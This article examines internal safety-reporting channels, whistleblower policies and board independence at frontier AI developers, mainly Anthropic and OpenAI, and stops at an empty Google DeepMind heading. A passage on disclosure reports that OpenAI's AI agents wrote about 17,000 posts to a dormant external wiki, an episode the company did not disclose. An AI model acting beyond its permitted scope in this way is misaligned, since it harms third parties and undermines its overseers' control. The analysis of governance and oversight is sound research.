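# Internal safety reporting and board independence at frontier AI developers

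## Safety policies, boards and what independence means

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Internal safety reporting means the routes by which their employees can tell someone with authority that the company is breaking its own safety rules. Board independence matters because these reports can end with the directors, who can overrule the chief executive, at least on paper. Whether they would do so over a safety complaint depends a good deal on who chose them, what they own and what they are told.

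### What the policies promise

Several of these developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it then requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. People often use Anthropic's term for any policy of this kind.

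In such a policy, the company names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and commits to having certain protections in place if it finds it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers models that could significantly help a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests), access controls and security measures for such models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is structured similarly, with three "Tracked Categories" of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities.

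Anthropic (2026) called its safety policy voluntary when it announced version 3.0 in February. That version also narrowed the policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations on its own. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals on which it will grade itself. Its firmer commitments are mostly procedural, such as a Risk Report every three to six months and a process for staff to report noncompliance. It also makes at least one substantive commitment, which is to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant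 lead.

OpenAI's document has drawn a similar complaint. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it better structured than its predecessor but tentatively concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify what level of assurance the safeguards must reach. This vagueness matters to anyone thinking of filing a report, because it is much harder for an employee to show that the company's "strong argument" for safety was weak than to show that the company skipped a promised test.

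A developer can breach its safety policy without breaking the law. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that current law does not require, and it keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### Why enforcement depends on insiders

Frontier AI developers design, run and grade their own capability tests. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments. In November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, which it defines as a doubling of the pace of progress.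 According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a judgement, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Outsiders could not have reached either conclusion independently, or known if the company had reached the same conclusion without disclosing it.

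In 2024, after a year under its first safety policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses, modest examples of what an insider might report. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Tests in one area were not explicitly designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, which testers use to get a model's best performance, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step.

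Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and it may well have been. Still, the last lapse is worrying because a model tested without those techniques can look weaker than it is, so a careless test can produce a reassuring score. The people who ran the test can spot this problem, but a reader who sees only the score cannot.

Anthropic has committed to sharing each final Risk Report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees, but it publishes only a redacted version. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one of the systems it covers only as "Model 2".

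Outsiders can also learn some of what employees know. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), Anthropic recently gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as an employee has. Its policy also provides for a roughly annual third-party review, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. These arrangements narrow the gap between outsiders and employees, but they exist because the company agreed to them, and six external researchers will miss things that an engineer who works there would notice. Outsiders are no better placed to judge governance. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), said it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure.

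### How a company is governed

Anthropic describes the standard arrangement in its announcement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stockholders elect the directors and may remove them. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Some companies give part of the stockholders' power over the board to another body. At Anthropic, the trust elects a majority of the board, and at OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company.

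Boards have authority over management, but their information comes mostly through the chief executive. Outside directors work part-time and depend on papers that management prepares. Anthropic's handling of Risk Reports is a fairly typical example. Internal experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees compliance with the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway.

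A board in this position can have all the legal power it needs and still not know when to use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 because, they said, he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

One of the two legal forms common among these companies is the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it does not make them answerable to the public if they do not, as Anthropic pointed out when it explained why it also wanted a trust. An employee with a complaint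 therefore has no new person to take it to.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder elects most of the board, so the stock exchange exempts it from some independence rules. Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over board seats. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Nasdaq ordinarily expects independent directors to handle board nominations, but Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the nominating committee. The label alone doesn't show who could overrule a founder, because it covers both companies controlled by their founder and companies controlled by a disinterested trust.

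### What a chief executive may have at stake

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 put figures on conflicts that are harder to measure elsewhere.

Equity is the most obvious conflict of interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites the amended prospectus as showing that Dario Amodei held 245,259,100 shares at the end of September. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* gives the offering price as $83, which would make those shares worth about $20.4 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising any stock options included in the count. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, he would lose roughly $1 billion on paper.

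Revenue also gives Anthropic a reason not to hold back a model. The company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months. Most customers pay by use, so a model on hold earns nothing from them, while the company's costs continue. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases.

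Competition is another source of pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to competitors unless it automates its own research, an activity that one of its safety thresholds covers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* that a public listing would add to the pressure to stay ahead. Both men are critics, but Anthropic concedes in its policy that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

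Reputation is a less tangible interest. A chief executive who has told customers, legislators and recruits that his company is more careful than its competitors has a personal reason to want any finding to the contrary played down.

The remaining conflict of interest arises when a chief executive has to judge a report about his own decision, even if he owns no shares. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on a Risk Report jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, Stokel-Walker reports, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the release decision. So a report that a model was released without its required safeguards will very often concern a decision that the chief executive approved, and to uphold it he would have to find against himself.

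These interests don't all favour release. A catastrophe would hurt the share price far more than a delay would, and acting carefully protects a valuable reputation for care. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence that a chief executive with $20 billion in stock will sometimes hold back a release. It is weaker evidence about reporting channels, because an employee needs them most when the chief executive has looked at the same facts and decided to release.

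### Anonymity, confidentiality and independence

Companies tend to advertise reporting channels as safe, and the word runs together three properties that have little to do with one another.

Anonymity means that nobody knows who made the report, while confidentiality means that a few people know and keep it to themselves. Both protect the reporter. A recipient is independent if they do not answer to the person the report is about.

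A reporting channel can be anonymous, confidential or independent without being the other two. A web form that records no names but sends reports to the chief executive's deputy is anonymous but not independent. A director whom the chief executive cannot remove is an independent recipient, but the channel is not confidential if that director reveals the reporter's name at the next meeting. Anthropic's policy lets staff report anonymously or by name and choose among recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent requirement for reports about the chief executive.

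Anonymity also protects reporters less than it appears to in this setting. If four people knew that a test was skipped, an unsigned report about it has four possible authors. And anonymity makes complaints harder to investigate, because an investigator who cannot question the author may have to close a technical complaint that one conversation would have cleared up.

### Formal independence and independence on the matter in hand

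Stock exchanges have their own definitions of independence. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, a director is generally not independent if the company has employed her within the past three years, if a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time, or if she has received more than a set sum from it beyond her director's fees. Even if none of these applies, the board must decide whether any other relationship would interfere with her judgement. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify her.

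Suppose a retired hospital executive joins a developer's board with no family or business ties to anyone there, and so passes the stock exchange's independence test. The company pays her partly in shares, as is common, and hers are now worth $6 million. In March she voted for a launch schedule that an engineer now alleges left no time for the required biological tests. To uphold the complaint, she would have to fault her own vote and probably reduce the value of her own savings. The exchange's test doesn't detect either conflict because it covers her general ties to the company, not her stake in a particular decision.

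Some independence tests are stricter. Anthropic says the members of its trust hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. Its policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having any financial interest in Anthropic, or any family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. It also warns against choosing a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These rules come much closer to ensuring independence on the specific matter under review than Nasdaq's requirements for directors. But rules about money and relationships would not cover the vote in March. Someone would also have to check, for each complaint, whether the person judging it took part in the decision.

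### Four questions to ask of any channel

Four questions bring most of this down to something a reader can check against a company's documents:

1. Who receives the report first?
2. Who appointed that person, and who can remove them?
3. Does the full report arrive in time?
4. What can the recipient stop?

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that her colleagues ran the biological-weapons tests on an older version of a model, and that nobody has tested the version due for release in nine days. She fills in the company's reporting form, which goes to the head of compliance. The chief executive, who has already approved the release date, hired the head of compliance, sets his bonus and can dismiss him. The head of compliance has thirty days to investigate, and he can recommend a delay but cannot order one. The board will see the report in seven weeks, as one line in a quarterly summary.

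The first person to receive the engineer's report depends on the man whose decision is in question, the directors learn of the problem after the release, and nobody who reads the report in time can hold the model back. The company could still truthfully say that it has a confidential channel, a trained investigator and regular reporting to the board. Letting the engineer file anonymously would protect her but would not fix any of these problems.

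If the form also sent her full text to the director who chairs the board's safety committee the same day, the answers to the first and third questions would improve with almost no extra work. The answers to the other two depend on facts that the form can't change. If the chief executive picked the chair and can have her replaced, or if the committee can only advise, the model will probably still be released on the ninth day. If someone outside management elected the chair and only they can remove her, and if the committee can order a delay, the chair has nine days to get the right version tested.

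## How a report travels at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The document, dated 4 December, is called the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Anthropic released a revision to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The December text sets out a report's route in some detail, though, and Anthropic describes the revision mostly in terms of what it adds.

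### The route in the December 2025 policy

A report started at EthicsPoint, a hotline run by an outside company, Navex. It then went to a case manager inside Anthropic, either the RSP Operations Lead or Legal Counsel. The Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to investigate. President Daniela Amodei took over if the report concerned that officer. The board received "periodic updates".

Navex is the only outside party on this route, and it passes reports on without assessing them. It is useful because employees don't have to trust Anthropic's own systems. In 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote on a public forum that the link to an earlier version of the channel worked from a personal device, and even after someone had left the company. The platform gave reporters a random password so they could log in again to add information or answer questions. The December policy also provided for two-way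 anonymous messages. These partly solve a common problem with anonymous technical complaints, because an investigator can ask which test run the reporter means without learning who they are.

Anthropic guaranteed in the December policy that it could not unmask an anonymous reporter. The guarantee covers the software, but a report can still reveal who wrote it if only one person could have known what it describes. The employee who wrote in 2024 conceded that Anthropic could offer little in that case beyond its commitment not to retaliate.

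Anthropic's commitment not to retaliate has an uncertain legal basis. Anthropic treats an internal report about the Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected activity. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early assessment from a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, lists the legal basis for this protection among the points still to clarify. A breach of a voluntary policy may break no law, so an employee who lost her job over a report might have only Anthropic's own promise to rely on. The December policy left employees free to go to the authorities, but the authorities might have no law to enforce.

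AIWI also cites figures from the US securities regulator that give some reason for caution about internal channels in general. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had reported internally first, but so had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the figures don't measure the risk of retaliation. Some of the gap is also unsurprising, since employers can hardly retaliate over a report they don't know about.

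For anyone complaining about senior people, the gaps in the December policy probably matter more than its guarantees. The policy set no deadlines, although California law sets some. Employees had no appeal if the Responsible Scaling Officer declined to investigate, and no direct route to a director from outside management. The policy also had no rule for complaints about the President or the chief executive. If an employee believed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had approved a release in breach of the policy, her report would have gone to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The only other named recipient was the President, Daniela Amodei, who is his sister.

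The channel also covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why AIWI calls the document partial. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. This limit is awkward because Anthropic divides its safety rules between two documents. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its assessments of cyber offence fall under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations.

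An engineer who found that her colleagues had skipped a promised cyber test might therefore be reporting a breach of a document that Anthropic's anonymous channel does not cover. In July 2026 Anthropic still described that channel as specifically for violations of Responsible Scaling Policy commitments. It listed two other channels for safety concerns, an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements, but neither is an obvious place for her complaint.

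### What "the board" meant in 2024

The board used to be the formal fallback for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the employee's 2024 account, reports went by default to Sam McCandlish, who then held the post, and a reporter who didn't trust him to handle one could escalate it to the board of directors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's President, was responsible for those escalations. The December 2025 policy named the President as the fallback, so the same person probably still handles these reports.

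Other people in the 2024 discussion objected to this arrangement. One wanted the option of a director who was neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, in case the concern was about the chief executive. The employee replied that they would be comfortable raising anything they could imagine with either Amodei, but would now email another director if needed and would suggest adding that option. More than a year later, the December policy did not include it. The employee may well have been right about the culture at Anthropic, but a formal channel is mainly for people who feel less comfortable raising concerns.

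### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised the reporting policy to match. Anthropic says the new reporting policy "expands reporting channels" and lets employees inquire informally about possible violations. This should be useful because the safety policy leaves so much to judgement, and an employee can now ask whether something counts as a breach before accusing anyone.

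Anthropic's current commitments on reporting are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list no change to reporting, so these commitments probably date from version 3.0. Some of them improve on the December policy. Anthropic now commits to investigating reports promptly, whereas under the December policy the officer could decide whether to investigate. It also commits to documenting each report and its findings. Updates to the board are now quarterly and cover both substantiated and unsubstantiated reports.

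At least one recipient of a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be a board member, but that member can also be part of management. Daniela Amodei, for example, is both a director and Anthropic's President. Anthropic must also offer every reporter an alternative executive, and she could fill that role too, since she presumably doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic could therefore meet both requirements without adding anyone to the December route. It may have done more, but its public log of changes doesn't list who receives reports through the new channels.

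The board may also be slow to hear of a serious problem. Anthropic commits to notifying the board promptly once it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, so whether the board gets early notice depends on the investigators' judgement. Suppose a researcher files a report a week after a quarterly update, and the investigation takes ten weeks. The policy doesn't require anyone to tell the directors during those ten weeks. If the investigators then find no breach, the directors first hear of the matter in the next update, about two weeks later.

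An employee with doubts about a Risk Report might do better to comment on the draft, because nobody has to find a comment substantiated before the directors see it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback on each report, but only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic doesn't promise commenters anonymity.

Version 3.0 also reduced what an employee can report as a breach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. In Version 3.0, much of what Anthropic considers necessary for safety is in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of them anyway but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. An employee who thinks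 that Anthropic's safeguards fall short of those recommendations may be right and still have no noncompliance to report. She would have a much clearer case if Anthropic had justified going ahead largely by the risk that competitors' models pose anyway, and had not obtained approval from the board and the trust.

Fewer employees can now notice some problems, too. Before version 3.4, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reasons, that some of the material is very sensitive and that the company is growing, are reasonable grounds for restricting access. But Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. With fewer such readers, it is easier to work out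 who made an anonymous objection.

### Who receives the report, and who chose them

Under the December policy, the case manager was the first person inside Anthropic to receive a report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer was the first with authority to act on it. AIWI identified Jared Kaplan as the officer that month. AI Productivity describes him as a co-founder and the chief science officer, and reports that he took over from McCandlish, another co-founder. Version 3.4 refers to the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so it's unclear from that version whether Kaplan still holds the post. If he does, both he and the other recipient in the December policy, Daniela Amodei, are co-founders, as Anthropic's prospectus lists her as one. Both would also belong to the group of seven that The Standard reported has 50.1% of the votes on certain matters.

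Anthropic promised to create the officer's post in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research group. Version 3.4 has no rule on who appoints the officer or who can remove him. In an ordinary company the chief executive would do both, and nothing in the policy exempts this post. The same is true of the President, although the board could presumably remove her as well.

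Kaplan, if he is still the officer, has some practical independence because a chief executive would find it harder to dismiss a co-founder than a compliance manager hired last year. He also helped build the company and, like Dario Amodei, has a large personal interest in its success. That history might make him more willing to stand up to Amodei, but it might also make him more inclined to share Amodei's view of which risks are worth taking.

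The officer's other duties create a more specific conflict. He approves development and deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A report that Anthropic released a model without the required safeguards will often question something he approved. It isn't clear whether such a report counts as one about his conduct, which would have to go to at least one board member. He might decide that himself, since he interprets the policy.

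The risk is plausible because ambiguous breaches do happen. Anthropic listed a change to the autonomy test among its lapses in 2024, but the change broke the policy under only one of two readings. If an employee had reported it, the officer would have had to choose between them.

There is still a good case for sending reports to the officer. Many will probably concern problems like the evaluations that Anthropic completed three days late, and someone who knows the tests can quickly tell a real breach from a misunderstanding. An outside director would need an expert to explain the problem, and many of the best-placed experts work on the policy that the officer oversees. The officer can also act faster, because relevant deployment decisions need his approval and he could withhold it the same day. A director might have to persuade colleagues who meet only occasionally.

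These arguments support sending the report to the officer first, but not sending it only to him. They are weakest when he and the chief executive have already considered the problem and decided to go ahead. His technical knowledge doesn't help in that case, because the employee has nothing new to tell him and needs somebody else to examine his reasoning.

### How much employees use the channel

According to AIWI, Anthropic informally provided information about the use of its reporting system in a review of the Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AIWI gives no figures. Version 3.4 of the policy requires a Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, but it doesn't require Anthropic to publish figures on noncompliance reports. Even when Anthropic substantiates a report about a material safety risk,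 it can choose whether to tell the public.

AIWI was still fairly positive about the December policy. It noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The claim about regulatory pressure may be generous, since Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's law in the same month. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its internal whistleblowing system, although AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure. The roughly annual third-party review under version 3.4 could help, because an outsider can check whether the quarterly updates reached the board and investigations started promptly.

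The number of reports would be hard to interpret by itself. The employee who described the channel in 2024 wrote that they would normally raise a concern in a company chat channel, and that this happened from time to time. If most staff do the same, a nearly unused hotline is a good sign, but low use could equally mean that employees don't trust the people who receive the reports. AIWI suggests also tracking how many reporters stay anonymous, how many suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. If almost everyone who used the hotline withheld their name, distrust would look more likely.

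## How a report travels at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published its internal reporting rules in October 2024, more than a year before Anthropic did. OpenAI's reporting channel covers any concern about the safety of its technology, not only breaches of one policy. On 12 January 2026, the company replaced the original three-page document with a thirteen-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), which was still on its website in July. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

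### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI sorts complaints into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, such as through fraud, harassment or a leak. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's products or models could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing before a launch, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework.

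Staff can take either kind of complaint to the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service for anonymous reports that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. The Compliance team manages the line and can exchange messages with people who report anonymously. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. The original policy (OpenAI, 2024) also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had filed an anonymous report. The main text of the new policy omits that rule, although OpenAI still promises to respect requests for anonymity.

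When OpenAI receives a report of misconduct, it checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the investigation to a team such as Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. It doesn't explain who the appropriate manager would be in a complaint about the chief executive.

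At OpenAI, an AI Safety Concern goes to Compliance, which reviews it with subject-matter experts. They may conclude that it is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, which in practice probably ends the matter. Otherwise they may pass it "as appropriate" to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group assesses model risks and recommends safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee is the board committee that can require the company to halt a release.

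Which of these bodies hears the concern matters a great deal. Senior leadership may have made the decision in dispute, and it can also override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, urged OpenAI to remove that power. Only the committee belongs to the board. The policy gives the employee no right to choose which body hears her concern, and OpenAI commits to communicating outcomes only "to the extent appropriate", so she may never learn whether a director saw her report.

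This is still better than the 2024 arrangement, which sent concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, back to the teams responsible for those decisions. Compliance now has to look at a concern before anyone can dismiss it as a policy disagreement.

### What the safety track can settle

OpenAI states that the safety process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". It describes steps for establishing what happened, such as interviews and a finding on whether anyone broke a policy, only for the misconduct track. If an engineer reported that colleagues had skipped a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the review could therefore end without anyone deciding whether that was true, and a director who later looked into the report might find no conclusion.

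OpenAI's promise to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a case also appears only on the misconduct track. Compliance will often need technical help with a safety concern, and relatively few people understand, for example, how to test whether a model can assist with a biological weapon. Some of them will have designed or approved the test that the concern is about. Compliance may well avoid asking those people, but the policy does not require it to.

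There are good reasons to keep some safety complaints informal. An engineer who thinks a threshold is too generous isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing. An investigation with interviews and possible discipline would make her colleagues defensive and might discourage her from speaking up. OpenAI says it wants the process to help it make the best safety decisions, and a quick review by people who know the subject may do this better than a slow inquiry into who was at fault.

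The bigger difficulty is the review's goal, which OpenAI describes as finding out whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, a safety decision based on sufficient information. This test works well for some problems, such as the earlier example of the engineer who finds nine days before a release that her colleagues tested an older version of the model. If the executives who approved the release didn't know, they lacked sufficient information, and Compliance has a clear reason to tell them.

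Suppose the chief executive knew about the wrong version and approved the release anyway. He had the relevant information, and he is the right decision maker because the release decision at OpenAI belongs to him or someone he designates. Compliance could apply the test correctly and close the concern, even if the release broke the Preparedness Framework. It could instead send the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, but the policy doesn't require it to.

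Disclosure raises a similar problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. An employee who wanted the episode disclosed could have raised an AI Safety Concern, but if senior people had already considered whether to disclose it, Compliance could have treated the matter as properly decided. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, which could give employees a rule to cite if they raise a similar concern.

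An employee can partly get around this by using the misconduct track. OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies, so an employee who alleges that the chief executive knowingly broke the Preparedness Framework is alleging misconduct and can ask for an investigation. Intent will usually be much harder to show than the breach itself. For example, she can see that nobody ran the test on the right version of the model, but she probably wasn't in the meeting where someone decided to release it anyway. Another limitation is that the board committee the policy mentions for this track is the Audit Committee, not the committee that oversees safety.

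### Why OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion

OpenAI wants most safety concerns to come up in research meetings, launch reviews and policy discussions, because evaluating and resolving them "can be a high context endeavor", meaning that it can require a good deal of background knowledge. The need for background knowledge is also a reason for sending reports at Anthropic to an officer who knows the tests.

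OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for a company where capable people regularly disagree about risk, but it is less useful to someone who thinks a decision broke a published commitment, because a sincere and well-argued decision can still do that.

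The policy doesn't require employees to try ordinary discussion first. They can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line "at any time", and to an outside authority without telling OpenAI. The policy protects good-faith reporters from retaliation either way. But OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid except in legally protected disclosures. That distinction can be contentious. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety researchers dispute OpenAI's claim that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

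### Which complaints have deadlines

For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, discrimination and harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation.

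None of these deadlines appears in the section on AI Safety Concerns, so the policy gives an employee who reports a colleague's expense fraud a clearer timetable than one who reports a missing biological-weapons test. Compliance says it will tell the reporter when it has finished its review, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the policy that the team helps ensure "timely consideration". The team may acknowledge safety reports just as quickly in practice, since it also runs the Integrity Line.

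Applying the misconduct deadlines to safety concerns would not be enough. OpenAI could acknowledge the engineer's complaint after two days without examining it, and an update after 30 days would reach her three weeks after the model's release. She needs a deadline for getting her report to someone who can delay the launch, and neither of OpenAI's tracks has one.

Similarly, a safety concern doesn't by itself trigger the retaliation check, even though the reporter may have criticised the work of people who influence her pay. If they retaliate, she can report that as misconduct, and the deadlines will apply to her new complaint, but she has to recognise the retaliation and come forward again.

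### What AIWI found

AIWI, which also assessed Anthropic's policy, had evaluated OpenAI's 2024 rules and sent its findings to the company's leadership. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the rules. AIWI's preliminary assessment of the new version, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (27 January 2026), found that it significantly or partially addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published.

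The three critical improvements were a central role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and the deadlines. Under the 2024 policy, staff sent questions and many complaints to the Legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company. Moving this work to Compliance partly addressed AIWI's worry about this conflict of interest. AIWI was probably too generous about the deadlines, which it counted as an improvement without noting that they appear only under misconduct.

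AIWI also found several gaps. OpenAI hadn't shown how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. It gave employees no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee if they disagreed with an outcome. Its promise to get reporters' consent before sharing information that identifies them appeared only in the EU appendix. It didn't say whether it monitors how well the system works, or make clear that its promise not to retaliate gives employees enforceable rights beyond those they already have by law.

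The missing appeal matters most when the concern is about a decision the chief executive approved. If Compliance closes such a concern, the employee can complain again through the same team, try to reach a director informally, or go outside the company. In Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of survey answers from the companies, OpenAI included a board member or board committee among the recipients of reports, but neither its 2024 nor its 2026 policy names a director as someone to whom an employee can report. The policies' lists of recipients are only examples, so staff may be free to write to a director, but an anxious employee shouldn't have to infer that.

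AIWI advises insiders with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer before reporting internally. Most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, which can undercut the promises in their policies. The advice is in tension with OpenAI's hope that people will raise problems early and informally, but an employee who expects her complaint to reach the chief executive has good reason to follow it.

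### The campaign to publish the policies

This scrutiny was possible because OpenAI's policy is public. OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy when AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign on 30 July 2025, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

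AIWI argues that publishing a reporting policy does companies little harm, because the policy contains procedures and not trade secrets. The chip-equipment maker ASML already publishes its policy. AIWI also says that a large share of the current and former staff it interviewed didn't know or understand their company's internal system, although it gives no figures. Critics and employees' lawyers could hold a company to a published policy, which is much of the reason for publishing it but might also make the company hesitate.

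AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, compares how much each developer discloses. In June 2026 it still listed only OpenAI as having a public whistleblowing policy and system. All six companies in the comparison had disclosed that they had some policy, but none had published data on outcomes, such as how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them. The page is imperfect, since it also listed Anthropic's policy as not public months after AIWI had welcomed its partial publication. But AIWI's January assessment also found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies.

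### Google DeepMind

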